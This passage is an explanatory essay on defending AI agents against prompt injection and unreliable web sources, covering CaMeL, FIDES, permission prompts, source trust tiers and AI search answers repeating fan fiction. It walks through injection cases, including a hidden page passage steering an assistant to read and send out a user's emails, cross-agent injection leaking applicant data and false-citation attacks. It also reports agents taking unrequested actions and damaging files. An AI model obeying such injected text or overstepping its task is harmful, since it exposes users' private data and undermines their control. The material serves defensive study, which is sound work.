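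But the quarantined model can return a false value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits Google DeepMind researchers with pointing this out. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can put text in the notes gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there, even though its plan was sound.

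CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' system, addresses this with a fixed plan and a record of where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before either model reads any outside text. A special interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools, passing untrusted text to the quarantined model when the program requires it.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL gives each value "capabilities" that record its sources and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values derive from others, so an address taken from the meeting notes stays linked to them. Before each tool call, a small program called a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call. An email policy might allow known recipients and ask the user about any others, which would catch the false address for Bob.

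*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one. If the program creates a calendar entry only when a web page gives a date, the page can determine whether the entry appears, but it can't add a step that forwards the user's mail.

CaMeL stopped nearly all injections on AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the benchmark to groups of agents and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. The researchers had turned off the policies on tool arguments, so this protection came from the fixed plans.

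They also found that a hidden instruction could take effect when one agent passed text to another. In their setup, one agent read a database of job applicants, a second summarised the results, and a third sent the summary to a colleague on Slack. All three used CaMeL. An instruction hidden in the database did not affect the first two agents' plans, because both handled it as data. But the second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

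Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. It also made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

Fixing the plan in advance rules out some legitimate tasks. An assistant can't plan how to "do everything on my to-do list" before it has read the list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper that Willison discusses in a June 2025 post of the same name, openly acknowledges that its designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for better security. CaMeL also needs somebody to write and maintain its policies, which its creators describe as a burden on users.

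### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets an agent plan as it goes but tracks how far untrusted data has spread. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it.

Labels carry over when the agent combines data. A summary of two documents is untrusted if either document is. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both:

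readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read the other, only Ben may read the summary.

Before each tool call, the application checks the labels against a policy. One rule lets a consequential action run only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Another rule concerns where data may go. If *S* is the set of people allowed to read the data and *R* is the set of people who would receive it, the call can run only when

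*R* ⊆ *S*.

In the film case, the address hidden on the fan page isn't a permitted reader of the user's emails, so the second rule blocks the message. On its own, this rule wouldn't stop an injection from influencing the agent, but it would limit what the agent could leak.

An ordinary agent adds every tool result to the conversation, so under these labels a single web page makes everything the model does afterwards untrusted, and the first rule blocks it. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables outside the conversation, as in the two-model design. When the planning model needs information from them, a quarantined model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker could still force the wrong answer, but a single yes or no can't carry an instruction, so the policy can let planning continue.

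Costa and colleagues tested several agents on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last four columns of this table show the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
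| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped every attack even without FIDES, but they also cut the ordinary agent's average across the four settings from 84% to 42%. FIDES with policies averaged 50%, 8 percentage points higher. With o1, a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o, that lead grew to 16 points, and FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, so some of the remaining failures, such as GPT-4o confusing variable names, would probably be rarer today.

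Other losses would remain with any model. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to make a payment. The policies are supposed to block the agent from following such instructions. The right next step depended on what the agent had read in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, where most requests could be planned in advance.

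The zeros in the table also depend on two choices Costa and colleagues made. They labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but the developer of a real application has to label data without knowing where an attack will come. They also excluded attacks that changed the text of a message without changing the agent's actions or leaking confidential data. That suits a test of whether an attacker can take control of an agent, but it leaves out harms like a false release date. They acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and that preventing this would take a stricter policy.

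### Asking the user

Many of these designs ask the user to decide when a rule can't resolve the question. This protects the user only if they read the request and can tell that something is wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one prompt per session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

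The testers' own files were not at risk, and people may take more care on their own computers. Anthropic also used the result to support replacing most permission prompts with an automatic reviewer. But the decline over a session is consistent with people getting tired of answering prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

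Some users turn on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of permission prompts per session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent acted under automatic approval.

People outside the software industry also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

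Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The study involved no injections, but a deceived assistant would need the same kind of approval.

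How well people judge an agent's request can depend heavily on what the approval prompt shows them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

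The volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% when shown the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% when that information came with a sentence stating what the action would do. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, so the clearest benefit came from giving people the missing facts. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds with the most informative one. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use, and people who rarely see an unsafe request may pay less attention.

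Commercial products don't yet offer much between constant permission prompts and none. Michael and Roesner examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most asked the user for permission often or relied on an automatic reviewer that the user could barely inspect or control. Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its rate stayed flat through long sessions. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it, so that result is mostly due to the models. The reviewer is also a model and can make mistakes. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of a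 set of attacks designed to defeat it.

This kind of reviewer is better than a person who approves everything, but gives less protection than removing a tool the task doesn't need. Approval prompts are likely to work best when they are rare and show exactly what will happen, who will receive the data and where the data came from.

### Permissions for the film question

The film request needs very little access, even though the user has also connected the assistant to email. An application could set permissions to match before the first search.

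| Action | Permission | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Automatic, with queries based only on the user's question | Private data in a search query | The results include false statements and injections |
| Fetch a link found on a page | Automatic if the exact address is in an independent public index, otherwise blocked | Private data in a web address | The page is public but unreliable |
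| Write to the calendar | One new entry in the user's own calendar, with no guests and no access to other entries | Invitations to strangers, and changes to existing entries | The entry has the wrong date |
| Send email | Unavailable for this request, as is reading email | Theft of the user's emails | Nothing by this route |

Suppose the model follows the hidden passage and tries to read the user's recent emails. The application blocks this because the permissions for this task don't include access to the inbox. The model then tries to send a message to the outside address, and the application blocks that too.

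The model might next put what it knows about the user into a web address and try to fetch that address. The application blocks the request because the address isn't in the public index. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, so the permissions have to cover every way data can leave. The application must apply the same check to image addresses in the assistant's answer, or it would have the weakness that EchoLeak exposed.

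The settings would have to change if the user had also asked the assistant to email the date to a friend. The application could take the recipient from the user's request before the model reads any page, and allow one message to that address. It could still block access to the inbox, since sending the message doesn't require reading old mail. A deceived model could put something silly in the message, but it couldn't choose who received it or include emails it had never seen.

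None of this helps with the false date. If the model accepts the fan page's date, it requests one entry on 6 November in the user's own calendar, with no guests. That request meets every condition in the table, so the application creates the entry.

The more elaborate designs don't solve this either. CaMeL would follow the same plan of searching, extracting a release date and creating an entry, whichever date the search returned. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case, in which FIDES copies meeting details from an untrusted email into the calendar. A stricter policy could require the date to come from trusted data, but that would block the studio's date as well as the fan page's unless the application had a reason to trust the studio's page more, which means ranking sources by reliability.

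Asking the user to confirm may not help much. A user asked to approve adding *The Salt Lantern* to the calendar on 6 November 2026 has no reason to object, because they didn't know the date in the first place. Naming the fan wiki as the source would help anyone who recognises it as a site for invented sequels. A wrong calendar entry is easy to delete, unlike an email that has reached a stranger, but the user first has to find out that the date is wrong.

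## How should sources be sorted into trust tiers, and where should the tiers apply?

A trust tier is a class of sources that a system handles by the same rules. If an application takes calendar dates only from trusted sources, someone has to specify in advance that the studio's page about *The Salt Lantern* is trusted and the wiki of invented sequels is not. The application looks up each page's tier by address in a list kept outside the model, so nothing written on the page can raise its tier.

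Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list source allow-lists, provenance labels and retrieval filtering as separate defences against hostile outside content. All three can use the same trust tiers, but the defences differ a good deal in effectiveness.

### What a tier can control

The most drastic use of a tier is to decide whether the application fetches a page at all. The application can fetch only sites on an allow-list, or any site that isn't on a blocklist. Excluding a page keeps any injection or false date on it out of the prompt, but also excludes useful details, such as the name of a minor character.

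A tier can also move a page up or down the ranking, but a low rank keeps a page from the model only if the system drops the lowest results. The film search returned three pages, so a system that gives the model the top five results would include all three, whatever their order.

The application can label passages in the prompt. A label such as "fan fiction, open wiki" restores a warning that the system may have lost when it split the page.

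A page's tier and the type of claim together determine whether the page may support the claim on its own. A canon wiki may be enough for the order of episodes in a series but not for next year's release date. The tier can also determine which tools remain available after the model has read the page. Reading a page should never add tools, because the user's request limits what the assistant may do.

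A film assistant could use these tiers for questions about release dates.

| Tier | Example | Fetch it? | Label in the prompt | Can it support a release date alone? | Calendar tool after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official for this claim | The studio's page about the film | Yes | Studio, official page | Yes | Available |
| Edited reporting | A film magazine's news report | Yes | News outlet, with date of report | Yes, unless an official page disagrees | Available once the user has seen the source |
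| Fan documentation | A wiki that documents canon | Yes | Fan wiki, open to edits | No | Only for a date from a higher tier |
| Fan fiction | A wiki of invented sequels | Only for questions about fan works | Fiction by fans | No | Only for a date from a higher tier |
| Unknown | A site nobody has classified | Only if higher tiers have no answer | Unidentified site | No | Only for a date from a higher tier |
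| Blocked | A known impostor | No | None | No | Unaffected |

Under these rules, the application would skip the wiki of invented sequels, so the hidden passage would never reach the model. Even if the page got through, its date couldn't go into the calendar.

The fan-fiction tier identifies the kind of site, which a low reliability score would not do. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, which cover about 8,000 domains, to grade the pages that chat assistants cite. The ratings run from "very high" to "very low", with separate classes for satire and for unrated sites. A satirical site can be good at satire but useless as evidence, and an unrated site can be excellent.

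An assistant shouldn't follow instructions found in a source, whatever the source's tier in the table. Reputable sites publish a lot of text that their owners didn't write, including comments and advertisements, and an intruder can alter a page without changing its address. If an assistant obeyed instructions from trusted domains, anyone who could get text onto one could instruct it. Einarsson and colleagues found a mild example of outside text in Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal. Reviewers flagged several of its pages as untrustworthy, and all of them were opinion pieces by members of the public, published in a section separate from the newsroom's work.

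### Weighting the ranking

A simple way to use tiers in ranking is to multiply each page's similarity to the question by a weight for its source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with the formula

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × *λ*(*s*),

where *q* is the question, *d* the document, *s* its source type and *λ*(*s*) the weight for that type. They set the weights by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system took the 15 documents most similar to the question, reordered them by the new score and kept five.

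Here is the formula applied to the film question, with invented similarity values. The studio's page gets the weight for government sources because it is the closest thing to an official source.

| Page | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan wiki, labelled user-generated | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Studio's page, labelled official | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Fan wiki's text on a page falsely labelled official | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
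| Studio's page, labelled unknown | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The fan wiki ranks above the studio when similarity alone sets the score. Correct labels put the studio first, and rewording the wiki page can't change that, because even a perfect similarity of 1 would give it a score of only 0.40. The same invented text ranks first if its label is false. The last row shows a more ordinary failure, in which nobody has classified the studio's new website, so it ranks below the fan wiki.

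Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested ten questions on a collection of 120 health documents. With source weights, the share of the top five results that were on topic rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Because source weights contain no information about topic, they can raise this share only if on-topic documents tend to have higher weights than the others, which may hold for this small collection but not for the web. The measure also doesn't show whether the documents are true.

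Ten documents with false or misleading medical claims, which the researchers had written to resemble the questions, provide a better test of protection. Their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places across the ten questions. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The researchers suggest that the weights sometimes pushed out harmless documents from low-rated sources, which let a false one move up. With so few questions, a difference of two places could easily be chance.

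This was also a favourable test, because the false documents were correctly labelled and so received low weights. False documents with labels from a higher tier were harder to keep out. The weights had to differ widely to have much effect. On four of the questions, precision was 0.50 without weights, 0.55 when the highest and lowest weights were 0.25 apart, and 0.80 when they were 0.65 apart.

Some systems try to work out reliability automatically. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested an optional step that raises a document's weight according to the weights of its three nearest neighbours:

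*λ*′(*d*) = *λ*(*d*) + 0.10 × Σ sim(*d*, *n*) *λ*(*n*).

It made little difference in their collection, but it would raise a page's weight for resembling good sources. A fan page whose neighbours were three official pages, each with a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 0.90, would rise from 0.40 to about 0.62, while the official pages would stop at the maximum of 1. *AuthRank* (2025) calculates authority from citations between documents, much as early web search ranked pages by their links. The paper reports that one version gave false claims high authority when they were mixed with many true ones. A fan wiki with accurate plot summaries and a news section full of gossip fits that description well.

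### Asking the model and enforcing a rule

Instead of building a filter, a designer can list trusted sites in the prompt and ask the model to prefer them. Einarsson and colleagues did this for web search in their Icelandic public information service, and their prompt also told the model to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Reviewers still flagged sources in 35% of the web answers, and 87 of their 110 flags were for untrustworthy sources.

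The researchers then put the same 287 questions to the system twice, once with the list in the prompt and once without it. Listed domains received 12% of the 1,330 citations without the list and 21% of the 1,183 citations with it. The request therefore had an effect, but about four in five citations still went to other domains. Many of those sources may have been good; the test measured whether the model followed the list, not whether its sources were reliable.

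Enforcing a trust rule in code can guarantee the result. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that looks up each document's domain in a table of trust scores. One of its filters keeps the three best documents that are relevant and have a score of at least 0.7. Documents below that score never reach the model, so 100% of citations are to approved domains by construction. The system gives unlisted domains a score of 0, so the filter excludes new and obscure sites along with bad ones.

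Labels in the prompt fall between these two approaches, because the application controls whether a label is present but the model determines its effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 12 models, none of them a current frontier model. For 3,855 news events, each model chose between three articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping only the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

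The same models did respond to instructions that named something specific to look for. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to focus on price. An instruction to take release dates from the studio's page should therefore work better than a general request to be careful with sources, though models may still often fail to follow it.

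In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the facts and the sources so that real reputations would not affect the results. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as an organisation's headquarters. Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media accounts. That order suits a film assistant fairly well. But every model preferred a table attributed to some source, even an unknown person, over one marked as having no source available. A label that gives only the name of a fan wiki might make a date from that wiki more convincing, so the label should also state what kind of site it is.

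Code can also check the answer after the model has written it. An application might require every release date to have a citation to a page in the top tiers. *CiteShade* (2026) describes an attack in which someone who controls one source gets the model to state a false claim and cite a different, trustworthy source for it. A check of only the cited page's tier would approve that answer, so the application also has to confirm that the cited passage contains the claim. This is easy for a date, since a program can search the studio's text and would find 18 June 2027 but not 6 November 2026. A claim about why the studio postponed the film would need a more capable check, probably by another model.

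Applying that check before the calendar tool runs is the dependable approach. The model can read whatever the tiers allow and propose any date, but the application creates the entry only if it finds the date in a passage from a suitable source. An error on the studio's own page would still get through.

### Working out whose page it is

Trust tiers assume that the application knows whose page it has fetched. Most lists identify sources by domain, which is too coarse for fan pages. Fandom, the largest host of fan wikis, runs thousands of them, each with its own editors and customs. A single rating for the whole host would put a carefully referenced canon wiki in the same tier as a wiki of invented sequels. When Einarsson and colleagues counted citations, they treated any subdomain of a listed domain as listed. That was reasonable for counting, but an allow-list that applied the same rule to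 a wiki host would admit every wiki on it. The list needs an entry for each wiki and, for a site like Vísir, separate entries for the newsroom and the contributed opinions.

A wiki page can change after someone has checked it. Wiki software normally keeps every revision under its own number, so an application can record which one it read. It can also prefer a revision that has stayed up for a few days, which gives other editors a chance to undo vandalism, but it would then miss more recent corrections.

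A new owner can also inherit a fan site's rating by buying its domain after it lapses. Each entry should therefore have a review date, and a change of ownership or a sudden change in content should return the site to the unknown tier.

Other publishers can imitate reputable ones. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) cites the "Doppelganger" operation, which created more than 700 fake news websites by copying the designs of real media. It also describes AuthGR, a system that scores a page's authority partly from a screenshot, using features such as layout quality and the number of advertisements. A fake site with a real newspaper's design would reproduce much of what such a system measures. The paper concludes that a search engine has to assess the publisher as well as the page.

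Relying on the model to identify sources is risky because models recognise some names more reliably than others. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its name but only 53% when given its X handle, apparently because the model failed to connect the two. The application can make that connection itself, for example by accepting a social media account as the studio's only if the studio's website links to it.

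Several pages can also copy one person's mistake and look like independent confirmation. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting tables from a government source and social media. With one table from each, models tended to favor the government's. When the social media table appeared twice, under two different accounts, all 13 models switched to it. Showing it twice under the same account had nearly the same effect, although this added no new source. When the table appeared once with both accounts named above it, the models still favored the government's table. The average shift was about 6 percentage points, compared with 34 for two separate copies.

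A retrieval system can use this result by merging matching passages into one and listing the sites that carry it. The merged passage should have the tier of the source where the claim began, if the application can find it, so that the wiki's date doesn't move to a higher tier when a news site reprints it. Instructions to ignore repetition helped in these tests but usually didn't restore the original order of sources. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

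Merging copies works less well when their wording differs. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) includes a test with three invented sources of different kinds, including a forum thread and a news article, that make the same recommendation without referring to each other. A program that looks for copied sentences would count them as three sources. This is a reason to require at least one high-tier source, not just a certain number of sources that agree.

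### Wikipedia's source ratings

The best-known public tier system is a list of often-disputed sources that English Wikipedia's volunteers have maintained for human editors since 2018. Its main classes are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated (which editors should almost never cite) and blacklisted (which the software blocks as spam). The ratings come from public discussions that anyone can read afterwards.

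The list rates Fandom's wikis, TV Tropes (a wiki about storytelling devices) and Wikipedia itself as generally unreliable because almost anyone can edit them. These ratings concern what an encyclopedia article may cite, so they don't show that most fan writing is wrong. An assistant that treated them as accuracy scores would reject Memory Alpha when a user asked about a minor *Star Trek* character.

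Several of the list's other practices are worth copying. Ratings can vary by subject and date. The *New York Post* ranks higher for entertainment than for other news, and the technology site CNET has separate ratings for three periods, the last and lowest of which followed its use of AI to write articles. Even a deprecated source can support an uncontroversial statement about itself. By the same logic, the wiki of invented sequels is a fine source on what its members have imagined, so the film table lets the assistant read it for questions about fan works.

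Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, says that context matters a great deal and that it includes only sources editors have discussed repeatedly, so a source's absence doesn't mean it is unreliable. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of Wikipedia with the AI-written Grokipedia, reports that the list covers only 880 domains and that nobody enforces it strictly. Generally reliable sources account for 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations, generally unreliable ones for 2.9% and blacklisted ones for 0.04%. The remaining 84% or so go to sources that have another rating or aren't on the list, most of which editors judge case by case. An assistant that used the list as an allow-list would lose most of the evidence Wikipedia relies on.

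Narrower lists are more useful for films and games. Groups of Wikipedia editors who write about one subject, such as video games, keep their own ratings of specialist sites that the general list may not mention.

### Lost coverage and editorial power

The practical objection to curation is that the assistant can answer fewer questions. In the Icelandic study, reviewers judged that 91.5% of web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of answers from the vetted archive of about 670 articles. Among the 179 questions they reviewed both ways, web search answered 82 that the archive did not, and the archive answered 8 that web search did not.

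The archive had not changed since 2013, so a maintained list would do better. Its failures were also mostly harmless, because the model said the material was insufficient in 87% of the cases where its answer didn't address the question. When it did have an answer, reviewers were more willing to publish it with minor edits (87%, against 72% for web search). But these percentages come from different sets of questions, and the archive may have answered the easier ones.

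For a question about a referendum, "I can't answer that from my sources" is often better than a guess. The same reply may just be annoying when the user asks about a cancelled 1987 tour, since a fan's website could be the only place with the answer and a wrong answer would do little harm. The unknown tier in the film table is a compromise. The assistant consults unclassified sites when better ones have no answer and tells the user what it relied on, but it doesn't act on them.

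The other objection is that a list of approved sources concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of restricting a public service to such a list for this reason, and they also doubt that AI providers should judge sources at all. Wikipedia's list has drawn similar complaints, including accusations of bias against conservative outlets and doubts about who the volunteers are. Schuster and colleagues add that no ranking of sources is right in every context, because interest groups can capture institutions and marginalized people are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the official account.

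Using expert reviewers doesn't remove the difficulty of sorting sources by trust. The reviewers in the Icelandic study were five social science students with a background in European affairs. Two of them independently flagged a source on only six answers, which is too few to tell how far they agreed about which sources were trustworthy.

But an assistant without a list also favours some outlets over others. The models that Khan and colleagues tested did so for reasons the researchers couldn't fully explain, and users couldn't see or change this. In the Icelandic service, web search never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in 287 answers. A few days later, the researchers repeated the questions with the same model and a nearly identical prompt, but collected the citations in a structured format. This time the system cited RÚV 50 times with the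 list of trusted domains and 50 times without it. Nobody had decided whether the service should cite RÚV. A published list would at least give critics specific choices to dispute.

Einarsson and colleagues prefer lighter measures, such as showing users where an answer comes from, having an independent body label sources, or letting users choose which sites an answer may draw on. Few mainstream assistants offer the last option. It would suit fans, who often know better than any AI company which wiki is reliable, but it would be little help to someone unfamiliar with the sites.

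The dispute matters more for some subjects than for others. Deciding which newspapers deserve trust in a referendum campaign is a political act. A release date is simpler. The studio decides when its film comes out, so we can put its page in the top tier for that claim without judging whether the studio is honest in general. The same page would belong in a lower tier for the claim that *The Salt Lantern* is the best film of the year.

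## Why do AI answers repeat fiction and errors from fan pages?

The wiki with the false *Salt Lantern* date is an invented example, but Google has made much the same mistake with a real wiki. Many Google results pages now begin with an AI Overview, an answer that a language model writes from the pages the search engine finds. In December 2024, the journalist Jason Schreier read in one of these answers that Disney's film *Encanto* had a sequel. He was looking forward to telling his children until he scrolled down and found that the sequel didn't exist.

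Willison (2024), in *Google search hallucinates Encanto 2*, repeated the search and got the same result. The overview described a film called *Encanto 2: A New Generation*, with a plot, two directors and a US release "scheduled" for 25 August 2024, four months before his search. The first link led to Idea Wiki, where fans write about imagined sequels and series, and the date came from that page's information box. The overview also included some facts. The directors it named had made the first film, and it quoted one of them, Jared Bush, about wanting to return to the story's setting.

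Some readers objected when Willison called this a hallucination, because the model had summarised the pages it received. He agreed that it wasn't the usual kind, in which a model produces false statements from its training alone, but he still counted it as a bug in Google's system. People often search for sequels that don't exist, so he thought the system should recognise these searches and handle them with extra care. Even comparing this answer with the day's date would have shown that something was wrong.

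### How a fiction notice gets lost

Idea Wiki has a notice that it is a "fanon" wiki, a wiki for fans' own inventions. An experiment in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) shows how an ordinary retrieval system can lose such a notice. The program extracted the text of each web page but left out the address, publication date and headings. It then split the text into 512-token windows, each overlapping the next by half, and kept only the window that best matched the question.

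With these settings, the windows cover tokens 1 to 512, 257 to 768, 513 to 1,024 and so on. A short notice at the top of the page appears only in the first window, so the model doesn't receive it when a later window matches the question better. It doesn't receive the name "Idea Wiki" in the address either.

Google's system may work differently. The link in the overview shows that the system had the page's address, but it doesn't show whether the model received the address or the notice. A model can also receive a notice and ignore it.

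### Horror stories in the form of records

The SCP Foundation's mock case files are horror stories about an organisation that captures supernatural objects. In June 2026, Dupré reported in *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities* that at least 20 of Google's AI Overviews had presented these stories as fact. When the search was "SCP-565", the overview described a severed human head that crawls along the seabed like a crab. It gave the dead man's name, cited DNA and dental records, and recommended the "official" document for further reading. It didn't mention that the story was fictional, although the SCP site has a prominent disclaimer.

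The overview named the SCP Foundation, so a lost disclaimer can't be the whole explanation. A large language model's training data almost certainly describes the Foundation as fiction many times. But an application that answers from retrieved pages is normally set up to make the model rely on those pages, and the pages that best match a code such as "SCP-565" are mostly written as if the object were real.

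Leaving out the word "fictional" is sometimes reasonable. Someone who asks who Luke Skywalker's father is expects the answer "Darth Vader", without a note that both characters are fictional. Most people who search for an SCP code are probably fans who want the same kind of answer. But SCP stories imitate real records, so a summary that doesn't mention they are fiction reads like a report of real events. As Dupré points out, a child who has seen a frightening clip may be searching to find out whether the creature is real. Adding "in the fictional SCP universe" would tell that child it isn't, without bothering the fans.

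Some of the overviews hinted that the creatures were fictional, using words such as "lore". According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026), some explicitly labelled them as fictional when Digital Trends later repeated the searches. Google may have fixed part of the problem, though generated answers can also vary from one search to the next.

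### The toaster that answered in the first person

SCP-426 is a fictional toaster that people can mention only in the first person. Google's overview began "Hello, I am SCP-426" and described the toaster's victims in the same voice. This resembles indirect prompt injection, because a web page contained a rule about how to speak and the answer matched it. The rule is part of a joke for human readers, but a model could follow it without an attacker involved.

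The answer doesn't prove that the model obeyed the rule. The SCP Wiki entry, *SCP-426*, is already in the first person, and its description opens with the same greeting. A model that stayed close to its source's wording would give a similar answer without following any instruction. The model could also have learned the joke in training, because fans repeat it in many places.

A developer could test these explanations by inventing an object, so that the joke can't already be in the model's training data. One version of the page would state the rule but describe the object in the third person, and another would use the first person without stating the rule. A model that spoke as the object after reading only the first version would be following the rule, and one that did so after reading only the second would be copying the style. This matters for security because a model that follows a rule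 in a story may also follow a more harmful one, while copying a narrator's voice mostly produces odd answers.

### Cats that were not on the cited page

PC Gamer's *Google's AI overview search results are so dumb* describes what happened when the novelist Chuck Wendig, who doesn't have a cat, searched Google to see whether he had one. According to the AI overview, he had a cat named Boomba. It cited a site called Wengie Wiki, which from its name is probably about someone else. According to the overviews from further searches, Boomba had died and Wendig had adopted another cat, Franken. Google cited Wendig's own blog for this, but neither name had appeared there. According to other overviews, he had more pets, had cancer and had publicly converted to Christianity.

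Wendig wrote a blog post about these answers and ended it with a joke about a cat that wears a little top hat and speaks limited Cantonese. Six weeks later, Google's overview also mentioned that cat and cited the blog.

The two citations to his blog failed in different ways. Franken was not on the cited page, so a program that searched the page for the name could have caught the mistake. The cat in the top hat was on the page, so the same program would have missed that error. Catching it requires understanding that the post was a joke, or at least doubting implausible claims such as a cat speaking Cantonese.

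### Questions that only one page answers

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested how easily he could put a false claim into an AI answer. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking.

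This was poisoning without prompt injection, and it worked partly because the topic was so obscure. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's record of searches for the topic is a flat line. Germain's page had no competitors in the search results, and no site had reason to publish a denial.

Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the claim. It may have judged the page better, or it may not have found the page yet, and a single test can't show which. The chatbots that did repeat the claim sometimes added that it might be a joke. Landymore, in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, reports that they seemed to take it more seriously after Germain added a line to the page saying it wasn't satire. This informal observation suggests a problem with relying on what a page says about itself, since an author can lie and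 an honest notice can get lost, as may have happened with Idea Wiki.

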